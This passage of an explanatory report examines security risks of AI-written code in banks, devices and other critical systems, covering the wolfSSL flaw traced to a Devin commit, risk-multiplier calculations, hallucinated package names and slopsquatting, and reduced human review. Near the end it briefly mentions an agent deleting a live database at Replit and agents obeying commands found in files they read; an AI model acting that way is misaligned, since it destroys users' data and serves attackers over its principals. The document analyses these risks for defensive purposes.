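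These standards mainly address malfunctions, and separate standards address attacks (DO-326A for aircraft and IEC 81001-5-1 for health software). IEC 62304 and DO-178C also cover only part of their sectors. IEC 62304 wouldn't apply to the clinic's booking site because the site isn't a medical device, and DO-178C doesn't cover ground equipment such as the router behind the FAA's outage.

Much of the software inside devices is written in C, and the repository studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI-written C is worse than human-written C. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Improta and colleagues selected certified software, so their results can't show whether certification would remove any difference.

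### Slow release and old code

Critical operators often release software slowly, which gives people time to find flaws before it goes into use, but the gain may be small. The curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted implies that holding finished code back for a year would reveal only about 22% of the flaws that people eventually fix. That assumes people search the code as hard as they search Firefox or the Linux kernel, which is unlikely for a private control system.

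Slow release also delays repairs. A web company can often fix its own servers within a day. If a device maker's engineers visit each device once a year, the average device waits six months for a fix. Even if AI-written code had as many flaws as human code, attackers would have far more time to exploit each known flaw in such a device than in a web server.

Operators of critical systems are exposed to the surge in AI-found flaws through their old code, even if they don't use AI to write any. Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the largest banks on 7 July (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She asked them to prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches, and to replace or shield unsupported systems. Banks had until 31 October to submit action plans. The letter is about attackers who use AI to find flaws.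 In it, she recommends weighing secure code alongside delivery deadlines, but she doesn't treat AI-written code as a separate risk.

### AI coding at banks and other operators

Banks have said the most about their use of AI coding tools. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. Machado listed coding and system maintenance among the growing uses of generative AI, but gave no figures for how much code it writes or how many flaws that code contains.

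Figures from individual banks are hard to compare. Goldman Sachs has equipped 12,000 developers with generative AI, according to Deloitte's *AI and bank software development*. The Next Web's *Wall Street's six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs* reports Goldman's forecast that AI could eventually write 25% to 30% of its code. Citigroup's incoming finance chief reported a 9% productivity gain in software development, according to AI News' *Wall Street AI gains are here*.

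If Citigroup's figure means 9% more code, the bank has much less of a review problem than Meta, where lines of code per developer roughly tripled. A team whose checks caught 60% of flaws would have to catch 63% after a 9% increase in code, or 87% after a tripling, to merge no more flaws than before. Banks may have sped up since, and productivity gains don't always mean more lines. Yadav (2026) argues in the opinion article *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that people can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability.

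Regulators are asking banks about AI, but mostly about risks other than the code it writes. The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators have asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, use AI agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Yet federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their formal guidance over the year, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

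The ECB may learn more from the banks' action plans, which it intends to analyse together. It has also postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so banks can concentrate on the new threats.

Outside banking, eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border, police and justice databases, has published a review of AI coding tools called *Generative AI in Software Development*. Its security section relies on Pearce's 2021 test of Copilot, Perry's trial, and Schreiber and Tippe's scan of GitHub files. So eu-LISA, which operates critical systems, was using the same small-scale evidence as everyone else. The agency recommends mandatory code review with static analysis, and a further review for common AI mistakes, such as passwords written into the code.

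The review also describes an experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed in which a model repeatedly revised its own code. After five rounds, the code had 37.6% more vulnerabilities. Surikov's repair loop reduced vulnerabilities instead, probably because the model was given scanner results showing what to fix. Operators therefore can't assume that more rounds of prompting make code safer.

The need for secrecy can limit which models operators of critical systems use, a problem most companies don't have. According to eu-LISA, the most obvious way to keep sensitive code private is to run the model on isolated local machines. That mostly limits operators to open models, which developers update less often, so they may write less secure code. Tests of the newest commercial models may therefore underestimate the security problems these operators would face.

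None of this shows how much AI-written code runs in hospitals, power grids or transport systems, or how often it fails there. Both depend partly on suppliers, because companies in those sectors buy much of their software and can't inspect its code. Banks have the same problem, and Buch reminded them that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced IT services.

### The wolfSSL flaw linked to Devin

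A flaw in a software library can reach many systems at once. Other companies build wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices, into their products. In March 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-3503, a flaw in its code for two methods designed to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. wolfSSL's *Fault injection attack with ML-DSA and ML-KEM on ARM* (2026) covers small processors in the ARM Cortex-M family and versions from 5.8.2 up to, but not including, 5.9.0.

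ML-KEM creates its keys from two 32-byte values. The program publishes one, called rho, as part of the public key and keeps the other, sigma, secret. It expands both into the much longer numbers that make up the keys. wolfSSL's code kept the two values side by side in one block of memory and found each by its address. An attacker who disturbs the chip at the right instant, for example with a brief change in voltage, may corrupt a value or redirect an address. If the chip then read rho instead of sigma, it would build the secret key from a public value.

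The attacker needs physical access to the device, and wolfSSL rated the attack as highly complex, with a severity of 4.3 out of 10. On 19 March, CISA listed no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. These limits make a mass attack over the internet very unlikely. But strangers can reach many devices in critical systems, such as electricity meters and payment terminals.

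Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar traces part of the flaw to an AI agent. According to its *CVE-2026-3503* (2026), a commit of 5 March 2025 that lists "Devin AI" as its author created the ML-KEM file with the shared block of memory. The later fix moved sigma to separate storage and checked the copied value. GPT-5.4 made the final judgement that the commit was to blame, with a stated confidence of 95%.

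This is good evidence that an agent wrote vulnerable code that ended up in a widely used C library, but much weaker evidence that the flaw exists because of AI. Human-written code for Kyber, the earlier name of ML-KEM, already had the same design. The commit's title, "Update Kyber APIs to ML-KEM APIs", suggests that the agent's task was to adapt the existing code to the new standard. A programmer doing the same job by hand would probably have kept the design too.

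The Radar counts such a rewrite as a new origin. Cao and colleagues instead check whether the project was already vulnerable just before the commit, and by that test the flaw might well have originated with a person. The Radar's link covers only the ML-KEM file, whereas the CVE record also includes ML-DSA.

One case is also too few to estimate a rate. Of the ten most recent cases on Georgia Tech SSLab's March dashboard, eight were in JavaScript or TypeScript, and only wolfSSL's was in C or C++. There may be few C cases because agents write less C, because C developers leave fewer signatures of AI use, or because flaws in C take longer to surface.

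Every maker whose product contains the affected code has to notice the flaw, rebuild its software and get the new version onto its devices. Operators can't rely on public lists alone to learn whether they are affected. Debian's *CVE-2026-3503*, a page in the operating system's security tracker, lists wolfSSL 4.6.0 as vulnerable, although wolfSSL's own record of affected versions starts at 5.8.2. Debian probably presumes that an older package is affected until somebody checks.

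A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, makes that search easier. CISA recommends that US agencies include one when they publish open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Such a list normally records components and their versions, so it would help an operator find wolfSSL but wouldn't show that an agent had written part of wolfSSL's code.

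### Official advice on AI-written code

In March 2026, technical staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that vibe coding poses an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, not a measured failure rate. The NCSC doesn't reject AI coding, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, called replacing human-written software that is "consistently vulnerable" a huge opportunity.

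The NCSC wants developers to train models to write secure code by default, and to use AI to review both human-written and AI-written code. It also wants the platforms that run the code to limit what it can do if it proves unsafe. These limits may be the most useful measure for critical systems, because they work even when every reviewer has missed the flaw. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* quotes the agency as admitting that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce".

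Horne's speech drew on NCSC research that bears on the base rate. Defects per line have stayed broadly static while the source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Doubling in 42 months is growth of

2^(12/42) − 1 ≈ 22%

a year. A system that grew at that rate would gain defects at the same pace with no change in the quality of its code, unless people also repaired them faster.

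The US agencies CISA and the FBI have published a list of bad security practices for software makers to avoid. SecurityWeek reports that the list also covers products that run on industrial control equipment and embedded devices. It applies however a company wrote its product. It is unclear whether CISA has a separate position on AI-written code.

SAFECode's industry guide, *Updated guidance expands AI considerations and strengthens assessment resources*, recommends putting AI-generated code through the same testing, review and validation as human-written code. Even with those checks, the total number of flaws could still rise if a team writes three times as much code.

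### What Europe's reporting law will record

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products on the European market, but only some of the rules apply so far.

| Duty under the act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Organisations that support open-source projects report them too | Not yet in force |
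| Products meet the full security requirements | From December 2027 |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the duty as covering "all entities". But *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting website, says the duty will cover open-source organisations only "once applicable".

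The reports will probably not record whether AI wrote the faulty code. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists the fields in the reports, and none is for who or what wrote the code. The final report on an incident must give the likely type of threat or root cause, so a manufacturer could mention an AI tool there. The form for an exploited vulnerability has no root-cause field. ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November and was still updating its documentation afterwards, so the fields may have changed.

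The act also leaves out much of the software in critical sectors. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation products have their own EU rules, and software that a bank writes only for itself is not a product on the market. CVE-2026-3503 would not have triggered a report even if the reporting duty had existed in March, because nobody had evidence of an attack.

The reports could still improve the base rate, because the law requires manufacturers to send them without waiting for a security company to notice an attack. ENISA must prepare its first trend report by September 2028, 24 months after the duty starts, but the act doesn't require it to publish the report. The form also has a field for the CVE number. Where the product's code is public, researchers could use that number to find the fix and trace the flaw to the commit that introduced it, as Georgia Tech did for wolfSSL.

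## Calculating the part of the risk that is specific to AI

Some of the changes that AI coding tools bring would also happen without them. A company that hired 50 contractors and gave its reviewers no extra time would also ship more flaws. To separate the risk that is specific to AI from ordinary organisational weakness, it helps to add one more factor to the formula for merged flaws, so that it gives the expected number of exploited flaws:

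code shipped × flaws per unit of code × share missed by checks × share exposed and exploited.

Only the number of flaws per unit of code depends directly on who or what wrote it. The amount of code shipped rises when a company buys AI tools, but also when it hires people or shortens its deadlines. The share of flaws missed in review depends mostly on how much time reviewers have and which tools they run, and partly on the author if AI-written code looks more correct than it is.

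The share of flaws that are exposed and exploited depends on where the software runs, how quickly its owners install fixes, and what attackers are doing, so it can rise even if the code stays the same. Help Net Security reports that the organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The share not fully fixed rose from 62% to 74%, a factor of about 1.2, whether people or AI had written the flawed code.

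### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before adopting AI, a company ships 1 million lines of code a year. Its programmers write one security flaw per 2,000 lines, its checks miss 20% of them, and attackers exploit 1% of those that get through, so the company should expect one exploited flaw a year. After it adopts AI, three of the four factors get worse.

| Factor | Before | After | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share of the rise |
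|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code shipped | 1 million lines | 1.5 million lines | 1.5 | 0.405 | 59% |
| Flaws per 2,000 lines | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 14% |
| Share missed by checks | 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 0.182 | 27% |
| Share exposed and exploited | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Exploited flaws a year | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.683 | 100% |

The table uses logarithms because the factors multiply one another, so the number of flaws each one adds depends on the order of calculation. Volume adds 0.5 exploited flaws (51% of the rise) if it changes first and 0.66 (67%) if it changes last. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so dividing each factor's logarithm by the total gives shares that don't depend on order. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses this method to split errors in forecasts of loan losses. *Measuring Energy-saving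 Technological Change* (2020) applies another method to economic growth, averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In this example, that method also gives 59%, 14% and 27%.

If the company had hired people to write the extra code and its reviewers had been equally overloaded, it would have expected 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 exploited flaws. AI-written code raises that to 1.98. The part specific to AI is therefore the 14%, plus any of the 27% that arises because flaws in AI-written code are harder to spot.

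The company might not have shipped the extra code without AI, in which case adopting the tool caused the whole rise. But it could keep the tool and still return to one exploited flaw a year if its checks caught 88% of flaws instead of 76%.

The multiplier for flaws per unit could also be below 1. The alert rates that Mao and colleagues measured imply 0.74 for all alerts and 0.99 for high-risk ones. The company would then expect 1.33 or 1.78 exploited flaws a year, both more than before adoption, even though the code has no more flaws per unit. When a multiplier is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100%, so it is clearer to report the multipliers than the shares.

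### How much breaches could rise

Most breaches don't begin with an exploited flaw, so a near-doubling of exploited flaws would not double breaches. Suppose a fifth of breaches begin this way, as Verizon reported for the year before its latest edition, and the 1.98 multiplier applies to 30% of the flaws involved. Breaches would then rise by

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.98 ≈ 6%.

The 30% is an assumption, but the age of flaws gives some idea of its size. Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted a curve on which about 30% of the flaws that developers fix at any time are less than 18 months old. A company that adopted AI 18 months ago could reasonably apply the multiplier to about that share of flaws. The share would be higher for companies that adopted it earlier.

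More pessimistic inputs give a much higher estimate. Verizon now reports that 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw. About 60% of flaws are less than three years and nine months old, so 60% would roughly cover all code written since early 2023. Meta's lines of code per developer rose by a factor of 3.1 in a year, which would raise the multiplier from 1.98 to 4.09.

| Inputs | Breaches that start with an exploited flaw | Share of those flaws affected | Multiplier | Rise in breaches |
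|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 30% | 1.98 | 6% |
| Verizon's latest share | 31% | 30% | 1.98 | 9% |
| Also, all code since early 2023 affected | 31% | 60% | 1.98 | 18% |
| Also, Meta's growth in volume everywhere | 31% | 60% | 4.09 | 58% |

The last row is extreme, because few companies have grown as fast as Meta and people wrote much of the code since 2023. It also implies that, if nothing else changed, exploited flaws would start about 56% of all breaches instead of 31%, which would show up in breach statistics.

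The calculation assumes that attackers exploit flaws in proportion to the number of flaws. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 suggest that this isn't always true, because quick exploitation stayed level while disclosures surged. If attackers are limited by time rather than by the number of flaws, breaches would rise less than the table shows.

The calculation also leaves out breaches through open databases like the clinic's, which Verizon classes as errors. An organisation with many vibe-coded sites would need to add those separately, so its figure could be higher than 6%.

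### Comparing changes within one team

An organisation can replace the invented multipliers with its own measurements, for example by comparing AI-written and human-written changes that go through the same review, tests and scanners. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for C++ code at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools recorded which parts of each change came from AI while developers were writing it, so the researchers didn't have to rely on signatures or detectors to identify AI-written code.

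| Measure | AI-written relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Correctness and safety warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.94 |
| Problems found by sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as reading the wrong memory | About 1.3 |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 |
| Reverts | About 0.9 |
| Reviewers' comments that block a merge | 1.92 |

The results seem to conflict, partly because the units differ. The warnings are counted per line and the other measures per change, and the median AI-written change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for a human-written one. AI-written changes got 1.92 times as many blocking comments, but the median one was 2.7 times as long, so they may well have gotten fewer comments per line.

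The 0.94 also combines two factors in the formula, flaws per unit and the share of flaws that checks miss. Tran and colleagues counted warnings in the final version of each change, after reviewers had asked for corrections, so AI-written code could have started with more flaws and lost more of them in review. To separate the two factors, a team has to count flaws before and after the checks.

The checks may also differ in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined review in public repositories for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those made with AI.

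The hardest problem is that people choose which work to give to AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* shows how much selection can matter. Changes that passed through Meta's automatic review caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but the system accepted only changes it classified as low-risk. The difference therefore does not mean that automatic review is 50 times safer than human review.

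Comparisons of AI and human commits have the same weakness. Khosravani and Mockus found that human bug fixes immediately followed Claude Code's commits only a third as often as Claude Code's share of commits would predict. However, 55% of Claude Code's own commits were bug fixes, compared with about 42% of people's commits in the same projects, so it was doing different work. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the same 22 developers' sessions with and without AI over the same period, which removes differences between people and between years. But the study did not control which tasks were done with AI, and the paper calls this the objection that more data could do least to fix.

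A company can measure AI's effect on its rate of security flaws by choosing at random, before work starts, which tasks developers may use AI for. Suppose 1% of human-written changes introduce a security flaw. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%, the company would need about 163,000 changes in each group, but it would need only about 2,300 in each to detect a rise to 2%. Most companies could therefore detect a doubling of their flaw rate but not a 10% increase.

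### Before and after adoption

A company can measure whether a team's output grew or its reviewers fell behind by running a difference-in-differences study, with another of its teams that doesn't adopt AI as the control.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this design at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so the study compares the change in each developer's output after they started with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

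Pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that developers reverted stayed flat.

These figures resemble the worked example in that volume is higher and human review is lighter, but they don't show how many security flaws went undetected. A missing permission check can stay in place for years without anyone reverting it. The revert share can also look low because the total number of pull requests grew.

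The study also shows how a control group can fail. After the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6, only 36 developers in the sample still worked without AI, which left few for comparison. The company had also introduced automatic review at about the same time as the target. After June 2025, AI reviewers covered 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author used AI. Because the method subtracts any effect that everyone shares, it would miss any change in security caused by the AI reviewers.

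The estimated size of the effect also depends on the method. Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The main estimate by He and colleagues attributes a factor of about 1.5 to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the study's data can't show how much of it AI caused.

The effect of AI is also harder to isolate when the control group uses other AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), the Cursor study, notes that its estimates measure the effect of adding Cursor to existing practice, which may include chatbots and code completion, rather than the effect compared with no AI.

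New safeguards can also confuse the comparison. If a team adopts an agent and a stricter review policy in the same month, the result measures their combined effect. In their study of written rules for agents, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at projects that had such rules and whose first AI tool was an agent. Only 3.8% of these projects had committed any rules before adopting the agent. The company should record the date of each new safeguard and, where possible, introduce it in different teams at different times.

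### Asking what would have happened without AI

Investigators can assess AI's role in a single incident by asking whether the same failure would have happened if a person had done the same task under the same checks. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about disease. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an exposure contributed to an outcome if, without the exposure, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened later.

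The part of the risk that is specific to AI depends on what would have happened without it. At Moltbook, a careful professional might have written the access rules, though one in a hurry might have left them out. If the founder would not have built the site without AI, there would have been no database to expose. For wolfSSL, a person adapting the earlier code would probably have kept the flaw. Anyone who says that AI did or did not cause an incident should state which alternative they assume.

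A general statistic can badly understate the probability that AI caused a particular flaw. Suppose people would write 100 flaws in a set of tasks and a model writes 110. The excess is 10 out of 110, or about 9%. If the model makes all 100 of the people's mistakes and 10 more, each of its flaws has a 9% chance of being caused by AI. But if it avoids all 100 and makes 110 others, none of its flaws would have occurred in human-written code. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a smoking case in South Korea, explains that such a calculation gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. The bound exceeds 50% only when the exposure more than doubles the risk.

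A better test is to repeat the task. The company could take the code as it stood before the faulty change and give the same instructions to ten programmers and to ten runs of the model. If six programmers and seven runs leave out the permission check, the incident is only weak evidence that using AI raised the risk. The evidence is much stronger if one programmer and nine runs leave it out. Egli and Balebako also recommend recording how many attempts fail to produce working code. The programmers and the model must not have seen the published fix, which is difficult to ensure after a famous incident.

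### Package names that do not exist

Some AI risks seem to have no human equivalent. One way to test this is to check whether controls against the closest human risk would also stop the AI one.

Most programs use packages, which are components published in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the invented names and publishes malware under one of them. If a developer or agent later gets the same recommendation and installs the package, the malware runs on their machine.

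In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), five models answered the same set of about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues that used the same questions, the average rates were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models in the newer test, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, are no longer the best available, and they answered without looking anything up. An agent that checks the registry before recommending a package should make fewer of these mistakes.

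Attackers have so far made little use of the names. About 1% of the 2,282 invented names were registered within six months, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from taking the names. If 3% of answers contain an invented name, all the names are equally common and developers install whatever the model suggests, about one answer in 76,000 would lead to the known malicious package. If all the newly registered packages were malicious, it would be about one in 3,000.

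Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public for six months, and attackers did not register those names any faster than the others. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models still suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports more alarming results for models that run on a user's own computer. It flagged 179 package suggestions, about half of which already existed on PyPI as suspected impostors or low-quality lookalikes. But the flags came from an automatic classifier, and some of the names have innocent explanations. For example, `taskgraph` belongs to Mozilla, and `haystack` is the former name of a real project.

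An invented package name can also spread through instructions that people copy. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, traces the nonexistent npm package `react-codeshift` to a single commit of 47 AI-written instruction files for agents. By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, mostly direct copies of the original. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The package then had between one and four downloads a day. Eriksen takes these to be agents following the instructions, though download counts don't show who or what made the request.

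People created similar openings long before AI did. Attackers have registered thousands of misspelled package names, hoping that somebody would mistype the real one, and Eriksen's search began with unpublished package names in ordinary documentation. Existing defences would therefore stop much of the AI version. A company that installs only packages from an approved list is protected against both versions.

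A weaker defence, blocking names that closely resemble real ones, would cover about half of the 104 package names that all five models invented. Of these, 54 were one character away from the name of a registered package, and four more belong to a section of npm that outsiders can't use. The remaining 46 are the most specific to AI, because they aren't typing mistakes and attackers can learn them cheaply by questioning the models. Churilov estimates that a similar search would cost about $1,160.

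### The same mistake in many projects

Wang and colleagues describe near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, but nobody has counted them. Kahn and Hastings found nine of 17 kinds of vulnerability in scripts from all three chatbots they tested, but the categories were broad and the sample was only nine scripts. The package names that models invented are better evidence of shared mistakes. On average, two models shared about 22% of the names that either of them invented, so most of these mistakes were particular to one model, but a substantial minority were not.

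When a model writes the same flaw into many projects, the repetition increases the share exposed and exploited in the formula, but not the expected number of flaws per unit. Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and ten of them do. An attacker needs ten different attacks if ten programmers made different mistakes, but only one if a model wrote the same faulty lines in all ten projects.

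When an AI model repeats a mistake across many projects, the distinct risk is that the mistake is harder to repair. Programmers also repeat each other's mistakes by copying examples from the web, and a shared component such as Log4j can put one flaw into thousands of products. But a component's maintainers can publish a fix, and users can learn of it from a CVE record. Code repeated by a model usually has neither maintainers nor a CVE record. Lovable's open databases are the closest documented case, since their owners had no new version to install. However, a company that improves its model can prevent the mistake in future code for all its users at once.

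### Agents with access to live systems

The Replit deletion didn't require a flaw in the code, so the product formula doesn't cover it. An agent that can change a live system can damage it directly, and an attacker who gains control of the agent can use whatever access it has.

Excessive access is an old weakness. CIS, a non-profit that publishes recommended security settings, reports in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges involved no exploited vulnerability. It says attackers often rely instead on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and misused credentials. If a company would be reckless to give the agent's account to a contractor who started yesterday, the account has too much access, whether a person or an agent uses it.

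Agents differ from people in how they can be misled. An agent may follow a command in a file or web page that it reads while doing another task, as the agents that tried to install `react-codeshift` apparently did. Deceptive emails exploit people similarly, but an agent can read far more text and act on it without pausing. Separate databases, narrow permissions and human approval for deletions limit the damage whether a person or an agent is misled, so most of this risk is organisational.

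### Code that nobody understands

A team that accepts code without reading it closely may be unable to repair it quickly when someone finds a flaw. In the formula, accepting code this way raises both the share of flaws that checks miss and the time that flaws stay exposed.

Human attention to code changes has clearly fallen. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in the repositories it examined, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had dropped by June 2026 to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on changes made without it. Most of the decline therefore affected both kinds of change, which would fit reviewers having too much to read. For the most heavily automated developers in the study, someone other than the author reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests.

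Fewer comments don't prove that people understand the code less, and the evidence on that is mixed. He and colleagues cite one study that found AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble changing code that others had written with AI than code written without it. People wrote the code in that experiment with an assistant's help, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote and nobody read.

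Companies have long depended on old systems whose developers have left, but somebody once understood that code, and there may be documents or former colleagues to consult. An agent's code may never have been understood by anyone. However, a model can also explain unfamiliar code, old or new, which may make up for part of the loss. A company can measure the remaining effect by comparing how long its teams take to repair flaws in AI-written and human-written code of similar age and size. If the AI-written code takes longer to repair, the company should count that delay as part of the risk.
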